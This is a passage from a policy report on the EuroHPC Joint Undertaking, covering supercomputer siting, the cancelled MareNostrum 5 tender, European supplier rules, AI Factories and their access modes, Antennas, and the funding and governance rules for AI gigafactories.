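The five-year wait between bids was meant to spread EuroHPC's machines across the Union. The reasons are partly political. Every member state pays into the EU budget, and at least 15 of them must approve a choice of host, so a plan to put every machine in three or four countries would be hard to pass. There are also practical benefits, since local specialists gain skills by working on a local machine, and having several sites reduces the damage from a fire, a power cut or a change of government.

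The case for concentrating computing power rests mainly on physics and cost. EuroHPC has a €60 million contract to connect its sites at terabit speeds, according to Wood. A terabit a second equals only two and a half of the 400-gigabit connections used inside MareNostrum 5, and a large machine has thousands of them. The links between sites are good for moving data and let a user in Sofia work on a machine in Bologna, but they cannot make two machines train one large model as well as a single machine could.

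A €20 million platform will also give users one login for all the machines. This weakens the case for spreading them across countries, because researchers have less need for a machine nearby as remote use becomes easier.

EuroHPC has spread its machines more widely than its money. Wood gives the purchase budgets for the machines planned before the AI Factories:

| Group | Total purchase budget (€ million) | EU contribution (€ million) |
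|---|---|---|
| First eight machines | 510.0 | 240.0 |
| Two exascale machines | 567.8 | 283.9 |
| Mid-range machines and upgrades | 153.1 | 53.6 |

JUPITER and Alice Recoque, the exascale machines in Germany and France, account for 46% of the total and almost half of the EU's contribution. Both governments also contributed large sums, which smaller countries could not have done. Mid-range machines for Ireland and Hungary were still in preparation in October 2025.

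Hosting a machine has not been enough to make a country a frequent user of the Union share. Three of the first eight machines went to Czechia, Slovenia and Bulgaria. Czech and Slovenian researchers had won none of the 289 large awards by November 2024, and nobody in Bulgaria appears to have applied. The machines may still have been very useful for national projects and training.

AI Factories have spread EuroHPC's facilities more evenly across countries. Ducznal's *The EuroHPC Supercomputing Infrastructure* lists 19 in 16 countries, with two each in Germany, Spain and Poland. Another 13 countries have Antennas. The EU is paying about €55 million for these, or about €4 million each, which is a cheap way to spread skills and support without buying more machines. Governments are now having a similar argument about the much larger AI gigafactories.

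### The cancelled MareNostrum 5 tender

EuroHPC's best-known dispute was over who would build MareNostrum 5. EuroHPC had chosen Barcelona as a site in June 2019. There were two bids for the contract, one from the French company Atos and a joint one from the American company IBM and the Chinese company Lenovo. In May 2021, after a long deadlock, EuroHPC cancelled the tender.

The official reason for cancelling the MareNostrum 5 tender was that a vote had not produced the majority needed to adopt the selected bid, according to an EuroHPC document quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Public tender for 200 petaflops MareNostrum 5 supercomputer canceled, future uncertain*. EuroHPC's director, Anders Dam Jensen, told the companies that the specifications were no longer sufficient. Politico, whose reporting the article summarises, also described a political conflict, in which Spain did not want to accept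 the EuroHPC advisers' recommendation of Atos.

Both sides had a reasonable argument. The IBM-Lenovo bid offered a more powerful machine at a better price, by Politico's account, and Spain was paying a large part of the bill for a machine meant to serve researchers. Barcelona also knew these suppliers well, since they had built its previous machine, according to The Next Platform's *Atos Wins MareNostrum 5 Deal At Barcelona Supercomputing Center*. Atos had a more European supply chain. Supporters of its bid believed public money should help Europe keep an industry that can build such machines, even if the first few cost more. HPCwire's *Nvidia Superchips to Grace Atos-Built MareNostrum 5 Supercomputer* (2022) reports that the Commission's representatives favoured one of the bids, presumably Atos's.

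The official and political explanations could both be true, since specifications written in 2019 would have looked dated after a long argument. None of these accounts includes both prices, so it is impossible to tell how much more the European option would have cost.

EuroHPC opened a new tender in December 2021, two months after Barcelona inaugurated the building for the machine. Data Center Dynamics reported an estimated value of €151.4 million. Atos won the main contract in June 2022, 13 months after the cancellation. But MESA, a media-industry association that carried the announcement, reports that Lenovo would supply the general-purpose section and IBM the storage software, both through the German company ParTec. The accelerated section would use Nvidia chips. The losing bidders thus ended up with a considerable part of the machine.

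The delay had one benefit. The original plan was for a peak of 200 petaflops, but the machine EuroHPC finally ordered had a planned peak of 314. The Next Platform attributes the increase to the delay, because computing power gets cheaper every year. Any late purchase would bring the same benefit, though, and Spanish researchers had to use an older machine in the meantime.

The voting rules would still allow such a deadlock, because the Commission can block a tender, and so can a host country that provides more than half of the national money. The rules contain no way to break the deadlock except to start again.

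### Rules on European suppliers

The 2021 regulation gives EuroHPC several ways to prefer European technology, most of them optional:

- Every choice of supplier for a new machine must address the security of the supply chain. This covers the risk that parts become unavailable, more expensive or less powerful than promised, over the machine's whole life.
- EuroHPC may act as the first customer for machines that use technology developed mainly in the EU.
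- The Governing Board may restrict which suppliers can bid, if it can justify this on security grounds. The EU's strategic autonomy, meaning its ability to act without depending on others, can also be a reason to limit participation.

EuroHPC has no rule reserving contracts for companies from the countries that pay. The European Space Agency, by contrast, tries to place contracts in each member country roughly in proportion to its contribution. EuroHPC would find this difficult, because very few European companies can build a large supercomputer and most of its member countries have no such company.

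Lenovo's Belgian subsidiary sued EuroHPC for rejecting its bid to supply Leonardo, the supercomputer in Bologna. In *Lenovo Global Technology Belgium BV v European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (2022), the General Court of the European Union considered equal treatment, sound administration and an alleged manifest error of assessment. According to the European Commission, the judgment upheld the "European approach" to procurement, which considers a bid's added value for the EU and the security and diversity of its supply chain. The Commission had supported EuroHPC in the case, so it is not a neutral source on the judgment.

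The preference is far from absolute. LUMI was part of the same call for tenders that the Commission cites as the prominent example of this approach, yet the contract went to the Belgian subsidiary of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, an American company. Tenders Electronic Daily's *Acquisition, Delivery, Installation and Hardware and Software Maintenance*, the official notice, records two bids for LUMI, both from companies in EU member states. A rule based only on where a bidder is registered would therefore not have kept out American or Chinese suppliers.

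Barcelona's latest purchase also relies heavily on foreign technology. In January 2026, EuroHPC JU announced that a consortium led by Fsas Technologies, owned by Japan's Fujitsu, and the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica had won the contract to upgrade MareNostrum 5 for AI. Science Business' *EuroHPC and consortium led by FSAS Technologies and Telefonica sign contract* lists the technology suppliers as Supermicro, IBM, VAST and Nvidia, all American. EuroHPC bought almost no European hardware for the upgrade, less than five years after a deadlock over European supply chains at the same site.

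Companies from the host country often get part of the work. ParTec is one of JUPITER's two suppliers, Telefónica co-leads the Barcelona upgrade, and Finland's Nokia will supply networking for LUMI-AI. These three cases are limited evidence, and a local partner can be useful for practical reasons. But a bidder that wants the host's support has an incentive to include one, so some geographic return may happen without any rule requiring it.

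### France buys a supplier

Atos, which had financial problems, sold its supercomputer business to the French state on 31 March 2026. The price for the business, now called Bull, was up to €404 million, including €104 million that depends on later results. The Next Web reports that Bull runs Europe's only supercomputer factory, in Angers, and builds the machines that France uses to simulate its nuclear weapons. France therefore had reasons unrelated to EuroHPC to keep Bull out of foreign ownership.

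Five months later Bull won the €387.8 million contract for LUMI-AI. The contract is worth more than half of the business's 2025 revenue of about €700 million, although Bull will pass much of the money on to AMD for the chips. France is not one of the six countries in the LUMI-AI consortium and contributes to the machine only through the EU budget, yet a company it owns receives the whole contract. Finland, the largest national funder, gets the site, about 41% of the computing time and some work for Nokia.

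France had no vote on this tender, which EuroHPC JU opened in May 2025, when Bull still belonged to Atos. For a future French machine, however, France could vote on a contract for which its own company was bidding, and it might hold enough votes to block every rival. This is a potential conflict of interest rather than a documented dispute, but settling it before the next tender would be sensible.

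The purchase also changes the old argument about European technology. Atos was a private company with a European supply chain when members voted for it in 2021, but favouring the leading European supplier now also means favouring a company that one government owns. The other members may still accept this, because without Bull they would depend even more on American and Asian companies to assemble their machines.

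### The European processor

EuroHPC also funds the development of European chips through the European Processor Initiative. The research programme's main product so far is Rhea, the SiPearl processor intended for JUPITER's smaller module.

Rhea has been slow to arrive. In April 2025, five months before JUPITER's inauguration, the European Commission said in one passage that Rhea already powered the machine and in another that it would do so later. That autumn, IT4Innovations listed the sections of each EuroHPC machine on which researchers could request time. It listed separate CPU and GPU sections for several machines but only the section with Nvidia chips for JUPITER, so the Rhea section was apparently not yet ready for users.

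Rhea would have solved only part of the problem even if it had arrived on time. It is a general-purpose processor, and AI training depends mainly on GPUs or similar accelerators. A newer EuroHPC programme called DARE aims to develop both kinds of chip, including accelerators designed for AI. Its chips will use RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions that a processor carries out. Anyone can design a RISC-V chip without buying a licence for the standard, so there is no such licence for a foreign government or company to withdraw. Europe would still need a factory able to make the chips, and tools that let developers move their work from Nvidia's software.

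The Commission describes the present situation as "total dependency" on American high-end processors. It expects both programmes to reduce this dependence in the medium and long term, so they will not help with the machines due in 2027.

### American chips and export rules

In October 2025 EuroHPC's working machines contained 30,324 GPUs, all designed by Nvidia or AMD, according to Wood. Another 27,104 from Nvidia were about to enter service in JUPITER, Daedalus and Arrhenius. The processors on IT4Innovations' list also all come from American companies, except for Fujitsu's, which are used in part of Portugal's Deucalion.

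Having two suppliers, AMD and Nvidia, gives EuroHPC some protection against high prices and delays. LUMI's 11,912 AMD chips made up 39% of the GPUs running in October 2025. The new Nvidia chips reduce this share to about 21%, but LUMI-AI and Alice Recoque will both use AMD chips. Having two suppliers does not protect EuroHPC against a decision by the US government, because American export law covers both companies.

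In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have limited exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world. It exempted ten EU members from the national caps, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. The other 17 would have faced caps, including Luxembourg, Czechia, Bulgaria, Portugal, Slovenia and Greece, which all host EuroHPC machines. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main limits took effect.

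The caps would have allowed far more chips than any of these six countries needed for a EuroHPC machine, so the immediate damage would have been small. But the rule would have put members of the same joint undertaking under different limits, without any decision by EuroHPC. Export controls of this kind apply mainly to new chips and would not switch off installed ones, so the machines most exposed are those that EuroHPC has ordered but not yet received. Under a stricter version of the rule, countries facing caps would have had more reason to buy a share of a machine in Finland or Germany than to build their own.

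## AI Factories: opening the machines to companies and AI training

Until 2024 EuroHPC mainly served scientists, and companies could wait months for a large allocation of computing time. In September 2023 the European Commission announced that it would open the EU's supercomputers to start-ups that wanted to train AI models. The law governing EuroHPC did not allow it to offer the computing power and services this required, according to the European Parliament's *EuroHPC initiative for start-ups to boost European leadership in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Council of the EU therefore passed Regulation 2024/1732, which took effect on 9 July 2024 and created the AI Factories.

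### What the 2024 amendment changed

The amendment gave EuroHPC the new task of developing and operating AI Factories. It also created a new class of machine, the AI-optimised supercomputer, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)29* defines as one designed mainly for training large general-purpose AI models and for new AI applications. A centre that already hosts a EuroHPC machine can become an AI Factory without buying another if it shows that the machine is powerful enough to train such models.

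The financial rules largely follow those for high-end supercomputers. EuroHPC owns the machines, and the EU pays up to half of the costs in return for up to half of the computing time. The main difference is that running costs now include AI support services. The EU's share of computing time depends on how much of the total cost it pays, so EU spending on advice to companies appears to increase that share. This supports the broad way of counting costs that the LUMI-AI countries seem to use.

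The EU funds upgrades less generously than new machines. It pays the same percentage as it did for the original machine, adjusted for the machine's remaining life, so a centre with an older or smaller machine can get more EU money by ordering a new one. This may be one reason the AI Factories plan 15 new machines and only one major upgrade, in Barcelona.

The new and upgraded machines must serve mainly AI work, and the Governing Board must reserve a form of access for start-ups and small firms. Only proposals for "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with EU values are eligible. The amendment does not define these terms, so EuroHPC has considerable discretion over whom to exclude.

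### The JUPITER AI Factory

An AI Factory combines a supercomputer with data, software, training and staff who help users. The host of an AI-optimised machine must run a one-stop shop, so a start-up can get all of this through one contact point. The factory in Jülich is a useful example because its main machine, JUPITER, is already running.

Fraunhofer IAIS's *JUPITER AI Factory Brings Exascale Power to Business and Science* puts the factory's funding at about €55 million, compared with JUPITER's budget of €500 million. EuroHPC, the German research ministry and the states of North Rhine-Westphalia and Hesse provide the money. Hesse did not help pay for JUPITER, but its AI centre is a partner in the factory, along with RWTH Aachen University and two Fraunhofer institutes. Their staff train users, advise on individual projects, help prepare data and adapt AI programs to the machine.

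The factory also includes JARVIS, a module for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. A training job can wait in a queue and then occupy hundreds of chips for days, but inference requests arrive at unpredictable times and often need an answer within seconds, so some hardware must always be ready. JUPITER's large GPU section therefore does the training, while JARVIS provides trained models through a cloud service and can refine them. JARVIS was still a plan when the factory began in March 2025, but Fraunhofer FIT's *JUPITER AI Factory Collaborates with NVIDIA to Support Startups and SMEs* (2026) describes it as part of the factory.

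The AI Factories have Data Labs. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, these labs connect organisations that hold data with the Common European Data Spaces, EU schemes for sharing data within a sector such as health.

Since October 2026, start-ups can also reach the Jülich factory through the portal of NVIDIA Inception, a support programme for young firms run by the factory's chip supplier. Rojas (2026) reports in *Barcelona supercomputer opens AI tools to Spanish startups* that Barcelona's AI Factory made a similar arrangement that month, when its start-up accelerator moved from a pilot to full operation. This is a cheap way to reach start-ups. Fraunhofer FIT calls the Jülich factory's wider services vendor-neutral, but companies that learn to use Nvidia's chips and tools on a free public machine have a good reason to keep buying them.

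### Nineteen factories and six machine contracts

EuroHPC chose the factories in three rounds. The table combines the sites in EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* with the machines in EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026) and the contracts signed by the end of August 2026:

| Selected | Factory | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Finland (LUMI) | LUMI-AI, on order; LUMI until then |
| | Germany (HammerHAI) | New machine, on order |
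| | Greece (Pharos) | Daedalus |
| | Italy (IT4LIA) | New machine, on order; Leonardo until then |
| | Luxembourg | MeluXina-AI, on order; MeluXina until then |
| | Spain (Barcelona) | MareNostrum 5, with an upgrade on order |
| | Sweden (Mimer) | New machine, on order |
| March 2025 | Austria (AI:AT) | New machine, no contract |
| | Bulgaria (BRAIN++) | New machine, no contract; Discoverer until then |
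| | France (AI2F) | Alice Recoque, due in 2027 |
| | Germany (JUPITER) | JUPITER |
| | Poland (PIAST) | New machine, no contract |
| | Slovenia (SLAIF) | New machine, no contract; Vega until then |
| October 2025 | Czechia, Lithuania, Netherlands, Poland (Gaia), Romania, Spain (1HealthAI) | Six new machines, no contracts |

All six contracts are for factories from the first round. Ten of the 15 planned new machines were still without a contract in August 2026, including all six from the third round. In spring 2025, VSC's *AIF User Journey* gave the middle or end of 2026 as the expected start for new machines, but LUMI-AI will open to users only in 2027. Some factories have started with existing machines. The Finnish one, for example, has offered companies time on LUMI since April 2025.

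The EU and the participating countries have committed more than €2.6 billion to the AI Factories and Antennas, according to EU Reporter. The six machine contracts account for about €972 million of this. The third round received just over €500 million for six factories, or roughly €85 million each, which is about a seventh of the LUMI AI Factory's budget. EuroHPC JU expects the whole programme to increase Europe's AI computing capacity fivefold (*AI Factories/AI Gigafactories*, 2026).

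### How companies get computing time

EuroHPC opened three access modes for companies in April 2025. They count time in GPU-hours, whereas the scientific modes use node hours. IT4Innovations gives these sizes and waiting times:

| Mode | Intended users | GPU-hours | Duration | Wait | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Beginners and small projects | 5,000 | 1–3 months | 2 working days | Technical feasibility |
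| Fast Lane | Companies that know supercomputers | 10,000–50,000 | 1–3 months | 4 working days | Technical feasibility |
| Large Scale | Large AI projects | 50,000–2,400,000 | 3, 6 or 12 months | 2 weeks after a cut-off | Innovation and impact |

A Playground award is enough to run about seven GPUs continuously for a month, which suits a first test or adapting a small existing model. The largest Fast Lane award could run 23 GPUs for three months.

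The largest Large Scale award is 2.4 million GPU-hours, enough to run 274 GPUs for a year. It is four times the largest Regular award for scientists on LUMI's GPUs. Training a model takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. If each GPU sustained 400 trillion calculations a second, the award could train a model with 70 billion parameters on about eight trillion tokens. Older GPUs, such as those in Leonardo, would process far fewer tokens in the same time.

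The two smaller modes have no deadlines or competition. According to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories*, a company sends a short application and chooses one machine. EuroHPC then checks the company's eligibility and technical plan, handling applications in the order they arrive. For Large Scale, the AI Factory Industrial Innovation Group judges the proposals. This mode has two cut-offs a month, so the longest wait should be about a month, compared with four months or more for Regular Access.

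Companies skip most of the peer review that large scientific projects go through. This matters little for a Playground award, because reviewing it could cost almost as much as the computing time. It matters more for an award of two million GPU-hours, which a panel must assess in two weeks. First-come, first-served access also makes shortages harder to see, because EuroHPC does not have to reject weaker proposals when a machine is full. It does, however, warn Playground applicants that high demand may make parts of some machines unavailable.

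Under EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025), small firms and start-ups working on AI get free computing time for innovation. Larger companies may have to pay for what they use. Like scientists, companies must acknowledge EuroHPC, help publicise the results and submit a final report, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*. Winners of certain awards from the European Innovation Council, which funds start-ups, skip the evaluation and get priority.

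EuroHPC JU limits these company modes to 30% of its own share of the computing time. If the Union share of a machine is half, companies can use at most 15% of the total this way. On JUPITER, which has about 24,000 GPUs, that is about 31.5 million GPU-hours a year, enough for 6,300 Playground awards or 13 of the largest Large Scale awards. LUMI-AI is meant primarily for start-ups and small firms. For them to be its main users, EuroHPC would have to raise the limit, or the host countries would have to give companies a large part of the national share.

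### How much companies use the factories

EuroHPC's published totals do not show whether companies come close to these limits. EuroHPC JU's January 2026 figures combine companies with scientists, so readers cannot tell how many firms the factories have served, how many hours those firms received or what share of the capacity they used.

The factories do not yet have common measures of success either. A 2026 call in CORDIS invites proposals for a project to choose and collect indicators for all factories and Antennas. EuroHPC should have agreed on these indicators before it opened the company modes and chose the last six sites, because it now has little basis for judging which kinds of factory deserve more money. The warnings about full machines suggest that demand is strong in places, but scientists may account for much of it.

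### Are 19 sites too many?

The most common objection to the AI Factories is that 19 sites spread the money too thin. The largest will have about 25,000 advanced AI chips each, and the European Commission itself wrote in 2025 that this was enough only for "middle-range AI models". The machines from the third round will be much smaller.

This is not a serious problem for most of the companies the factories are meant to serve. A start-up that needs 23 GPUs for three months would gain little from a machine with 100,000. Even companies with larger projects will reach EuroHPC's award limits before they run out of chips, since using 25,000 GPUs for 90 days takes 54 million GPU-hours, more than 22 times the largest award. A company that wants to train one of the world's largest models needs a different kind of site and different access rules, which the EU hopes to provide with AI gigafactories.

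The Berlin think tank interface argues, more convincingly, that the factories mostly provide general AI infrastructure instead of building on regional strengths, and that regions with few AI specialists may struggle to attract companies to their machines. Experience with EuroHPC's earlier computers supports this concern, since Czechia, Slovenia and Bulgaria hosted machines but hardly took part in the competitions for large research awards. A local support team could help, but it can't create an AI industry by itself.

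Having many sites also slows purchasing. EuroHPC has to prepare 15 new machines, and it was well short of staff at the end of 2024. With fewer, larger orders, the machines would probably have reached users sooner.

### Do research machines suit start-ups?

Most EuroHPC machines run jobs in batches, so users wait in a queue. Many start-ups are used to commercial clouds, where they can rent a server within minutes and keep it running as long as they like. A supercomputer also requires different software, and any computing hours a company hasn't used expire after a few months.

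The new access modes solve only part of this problem. A company can get approval in two days, and the factory's staff can help it adapt its software, but its jobs still wait in the queue. Waiting is acceptable for training, which takes days or weeks anyway, but not for an app whose customers expect an immediate answer. JARVIS, a cloud platform in Jülich, is designed for such apps, and EuroHPC lists cloud services among the elements of an AI Factory, but this does not mean every factory is suitable for them.

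A start-up adapting a language model for hospitals could test its software with a Playground award, do most of the training in the Fast Lane and try out the finished model on JARVIS. Once it had paying customers, it would presumably have to move to a commercial cloud, because the free computing time is for innovation. The factory would have saved the start-up money while it had little income, but the start-up would have to set up its software twice.

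Making the machines more suitable for AI can make them worse for other users. In 2024 EuroHPC's director, Anders Jensen, said that the new machines could serve both AI and science or be built for AI and "not as suitable for science", according to Science|Business' *Commission proposes ‘artificial intelligence factories’ in bid to give start-ups access*. LUMI-AI is a compromise that adds much more capacity for AI than for traditional scientific computing. Companies can receive up to 30% of EuroHPC's time and AI for Science up to another 25%, so AI projects could take more than half of it. Much of that time would come from climate modellers and physicists, who already face a shortage of GPU time.

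### Does free computing time distort the cloud market?

Free computing time is a subsidy. Global Trade Alert's *EU*, an entry in a database of government measures that affect trade, lists the AI Factories as an in-kind grant to small and medium-sized firms. At an assumed market price of €2 per GPU-hour, a Playground award is worth €10,000 and the largest Large Scale award €4.8 million. A European cloud company that rents out GPUs could reasonably complain that it cannot compete with free computing time, especially since its taxes help pay for the machines.

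The total is still modest. The EuroHPC machines running or about to start in late 2025 had about 57,400 GPUs. If the Union share were half of every machine and companies used their full 30% of it, they would get about 75 million GPU-hours a year, worth €151 million at the assumed price. The real value must be lower, because the Union share of some machines is only 35% and many of the GPUs are old. Some of these start-ups could not have afforded to rent GPUs, so their use of EuroHPC takes no revenue from cloud companies.

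The subsidy may even create customers for cloud companies, since successful start-ups need somewhere to run their products. Large cloud companies give start-ups free credits for the same reason. The objection will strengthen if the factories start running finished commercial products for free, or if the new machines increase the free supply fivefold. EuroHPC could reduce the risk by charging for JARVIS and similar services once a product has paying customers.

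### What an Antenna gives a small state

Antennas are meant to give countries without an AI Factory access to one. EuroHPC invited proposals from May to July 2025 and selected 13 in October. Each Antenna provides advice and training in its own country and remote access to the linked factory's machine, according to the call text published by DevelopmentAid. It may also buy a small computer for adapting and testing models, according to Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants for EU research funding.

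Greece's factory is linked to four Antennas, in Cyprus, Malta, North Macedonia and Serbia, and Finland's to three, in Iceland, Latvia and Switzerland. The Antennas in Belgium and Hungary are linked to Jülich, the United Kingdom's to Stuttgart, Slovakia's to Austria, and Ireland's to both France and Luxembourg. Those in Switzerland and Serbia also have links to more than one factory. Moldova has the remaining Antenna. Denmark, Estonia and Portugal have no Antenna but are partners in the Finnish or Spanish factory, so Croatia is apparently the only EU member with no part in the scheme.

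An Antenna gives a country little computing time that it could not get before. A Maltese start-up could already apply for free time on JUPITER, because the company modes are open to firms from every EU country. Malta still has no national share of Daedalus, the Greek factory's machine, and no vote on what hardware Greece buys, because both depend on helping to pay for a machine. Daedalus is a mid-range computer, so the Union share is at most 35%, and companies from all over Europe can use no more than 30% of that, or about a tenth of the machine. Maltese firms would get better access only if Greece gave them part of its national share.

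The advice and training may be more valuable than the link to a machine. Countries that win little EuroHPC time also tend to submit few applications. Local staff who know the rules and the software could help them apply more often, and would cost the EU about €4 million per country. A government that wants guaranteed hours would do better to join a hosting consortium, as Estonia did with €5 million for LUMI-AI.

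Some Antennas also depend on factories that have no new machine yet. By the end of August 2026, EuroHPC had not signed a contract for the Austrian computer that Slovakia's Antenna is supposed to use. In the meantime, Slovak companies can apply for time on LUMI or JUPITER, as they could before their country had an Antenna.

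## AI gigafactories: private consortia with a public minority share

An AI gigafactory should have at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the largest AI Factories, and EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) put the cost at €4–5 billion or more per site. That is roughly what the EU has promised EuroHPC for all its work from 2021 to 2027. In January 2026 the Council of the European Union therefore added Article 12b to the EuroHPC regulation. Under this new model, a consortium, which may consist largely of private companies, builds and runs the site, while the EU and national governments pay for a minority share of the computing time. EuroHPC invited bids for up to seven sites in July 2026 and has not yet chosen any.

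### The 17% rule

The EU can pay up to 17% of a gigafactory's capital expenditure (CAPEX) on computing infrastructure, and one or more Participating States must pay at least as much. The Council of the European Union left the consortium to pay the rest, including all operating expenditure (OPEX), such as electricity and staff.

Suppose the computing equipment costs €4 billion, the EU pays the maximum and the states match it exactly:

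| Payer | Towards equipment | Share of computing time |
|---|---|---|
| EU | €680 million | 17% |
| Participating States | €680 million | 17% |
| Consortium | €2,640 million, plus running costs | 66% |

Public computing time is proportional to public money, so the EU and the states together get 34%. This rule favours them because it ignores running costs. If the building and five years of operation cost another €3 billion, the public side would pay about 19% of the total for 34% of the time. The LUMI countries, by contrast, seem to divide time according to the total cost, including operation.

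Article 12b also allows a second method, which EuroHPC chose for its 2026 call. The EU and the states promise to buy computing time worth up to the same amount. They pay in instalments over five years, starting only when the site opens. The consortium has to finance the whole construction itself, but it can show its lenders a guaranteed income.

Under this method, how much computing time €1.36 billion buys depends on the price. If the €4 billion site has the equivalent of 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, the unit in which EuroHPC measures gigafactories, it would supply about 4.4 billion GPU-hours by running continuously for five years. The public side would get 34% of this only at about €0.91 per GPU-hour, which would repay the equipment but leave nothing for electricity, the building or profit. At €2 per GPU-hour, it would get about 16%. Bidders propose their own prices and EuroHPC scores them,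 so competition may bring prices down, but the public share still seems likely to be well below 34%.

EuroHPC owns none of the equipment if it only buys computing time. If the EU helped pay for the equipment, EuroHPC would own a matching share for at least five years. A consortium that later took over this share would have to give the EU extra computing time worth the share's remaining value.

### Pledges before the call

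A member state that wants a gigafactory must promise its share of the money before EuroHPC opens the call, so bidders know how much national funding they can count on. EuroHPC and the governments then buy computing time together. EuroHPC runs the competition and signs the contracts for all of them. CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* lists 18 member states that signed the joint procurement agreement. The other nine include Austria, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, which all have AI Factories.

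Eighteen governments have signed, but each pledges money only for a site on its own territory. With at most seven projects, many of the 18 will probably not get one. A country without a site can buy computing time elsewhere but does not have to. This is a very strong form of geographic return, since a government's pledged money goes unspent if the country does not get a site.

The matching requirement also almost caps government contributions. If governments pledge more than the EU contributes, they must either reduce their contributions to the EU's level or comply with state-aid rules, which restrict subsidies to companies. A rich country therefore cannot get a larger public share simply by outspending its neighbours.

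If EuroHPC rejects a site, a government that pledged money to it from the EU's recovery fund keeps that money. The government can still spend it on that site or on another AI or quantum project, but without an EU contribution.

### One gigafactory in several countries

A consortium can spread a gigafactory over several sites, in one or more countries, if it connects them with very fast links and runs them as a single system. At least one site must reach full gigafactory scale, which EuroHPC JU sets at 75,000 H100-equivalents. A project with 75,000 in one country and 50,000 in another would qualify as a large gigafactory.

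This requirement avoids the main weakness of distributed computing, because large training runs can take place at the main site while smaller sites provide backup or specialised hardware. If only one site reaches full scale, EuroHPC divides the EU money in proportion to the number of chips at each site. For example, if the EU contributes €200 million to a project with 40,000 chips in one country and 10,000 in another, the first site would receive €160 million and the second €40 million. Each host is responsible only for the EU money it receives.

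Several governments can also share the national contribution, for example with one paying €120 million and another €80 million. For a country that cannot attract or afford a whole gigafactory, this is the closest equivalent to joining the LUMI consortium.

### What the public side can block

Each gigafactory must have a public governance body, in which the Commission represents the EU alongside the states that fund the site. The consortium needs its approval before it can:

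- sign access agreements with non-EU organisations that might raise concerns about the EU's strategic interests or security;
- make major changes to its ownership, control or finances that affect the public funders' interests, such as a sale or moving critical assets out of the EU;
- significantly change the strategic purpose of the site.

The public side could use these powers to stop a foreign takeover, but not to set other customers' prices, choose the chips or reserve more time for European researchers. The consortium keeps its "management and operational autonomy". It may include its hardware supplier, in which case the agreement with EuroHPC must contain stronger safeguards against conflicts of interest.

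Control is weakest over the capacity that a consortium rents to large cloud companies. EuroHPC JU requires the site to screen users across all its capacity, including the part that a cloud company resells. But these companies may run their part under their own rules, without meeting all the sovereignty conditions that apply to the rest of the site. The governance body can monitor who uses the site and suggest further measures, but a cloud company can have thousands of customers, so the body would depend heavily on the company's own checks.

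### Donated time and a seal for national machines

The 2026 amendment also offers two ways to add national computing power to the common pool. In one, a state donates some of its national computing time on a EuroHPC supercomputer, AI Factory or gigafactory to start-ups and small firms. The state and EuroHPC agree on the amount and duration, and EuroHPC then allocates the time as part of the Union share. If Germany donated 1% of JUPITER, EuroHPC could make about 420 more Playground awards a year.

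States get no credit for donating computing time, but they may have a reason to do so when a project is too large for the Union share alone. EuroHPC can hold an EU-wide competition for teams developing open frontier models and give the winners free time at AI Factories or gigafactories. States can add some of their own time. The winners must make their models widely available to public authorities, researchers and companies across Europe, so the donor states would benefit too.

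The other mechanism is the EuroHPC AI and Compute Infrastructure Seal, a label for advanced machines that a member state has funded without a EuroHPC contribution. EuroHPC connects the machine to its network, and the state decides whether to share any time on it. To qualify, the machine must perform at least as well as "any of the established EuroHPC supercomputers". This could mean the slowest of them, which reaches only about 4.4 petaflops, or all of them, including JUPITER, the fastest. The first reading is more plausible, because hardly any national machine could match JUPITER. The seal costs EuroHPC little and commits the state to almost nothing, so its value to users elsewhere will depend on how much time governments choose to share.

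### What the governments bargained over

The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised the gigafactories at an AI summit in February 2025. The legal text followed in July, in the Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025). The Commission carried out no impact assessment, arguing that the amendment was "very targeted". This argument is hard to accept because the Commission now expects the programme to cost €30 billion, and an assessment could have compared private consortia with publicly owned sites.

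The member states' governments made the final decision, because the European Parliament only gives an opinion on this kind of law. According to the Council of the European Union, a working party of national officials discussed the proposal six times between 24 July and 27 November 2025 and examined several compromise texts. Ministers approved the amendment on 9 December, six days before the Parliament was due to vote on its opinion, and formally adopted it in January.

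The split between public and private money hardly changed during 2025. In a discussion draft from the spring, EuroHPC JU suggested public grants of up to 35% of the cost of the computing equipment, with industry paying the rest and all the running costs. Under that draft, the EU and the states could have paid different shares of the grant. The final law limits the EU to 17% and requires the states to pay at least as much. A poorer country can therefore no longer ask the EU to cover most of the public share directly, although it can still use EU regional or recovery funds for its own part.

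The negotiations also covered foreign participation. According to Agence Europe's *EU Council gives go-ahead for first artificial intelligence 'gigafactories'*, the ministers added safeguards for companies from outside the EU. The final text allows these companies to join a consortium under certain conditions, but an EU-controlled company must lead it.

The governments probably also added the seal, the donated time and the wider use of recovery money. All three are in the final law, but the European Commission mentioned none of them when it explained the main points of its proposal. They all favour national governments, which can keep control of their own machines, decide how much time to share and spend recovery money that was about to expire.

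Other changes affected only the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose but create no obligations. The Commission had written that frontier models would move towards artificial general intelligence "matching human capabilities", but the final text omits this. The Commission had also listed defence among the sectors that need large amounts of computing power. A draft by the Council of the EU (2025) kept defence on the list, but the adopted version refers only to science and industry. The deletion has little practical effect, because EuroHPC's Governing Board can still write special rules for using the EU's gigafactory time on security projects. The final text also mentions researchers, alongside companies and public bodies, as users who should benefit.

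### The call of July 2026

EuroHPC opened the competition later than planned. In December 2025, Table.Media's *AI Gigafactories* (2025) reported that the start had moved to early 2026. It also described an agreement for the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, to help turn the projects into proposals that investors might fund. EuroHPC JU announced the call on 30 July 2026 in *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

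The call has separate competitions for medium and large sites:

| | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Planned number of projects | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size in the first phase | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 |
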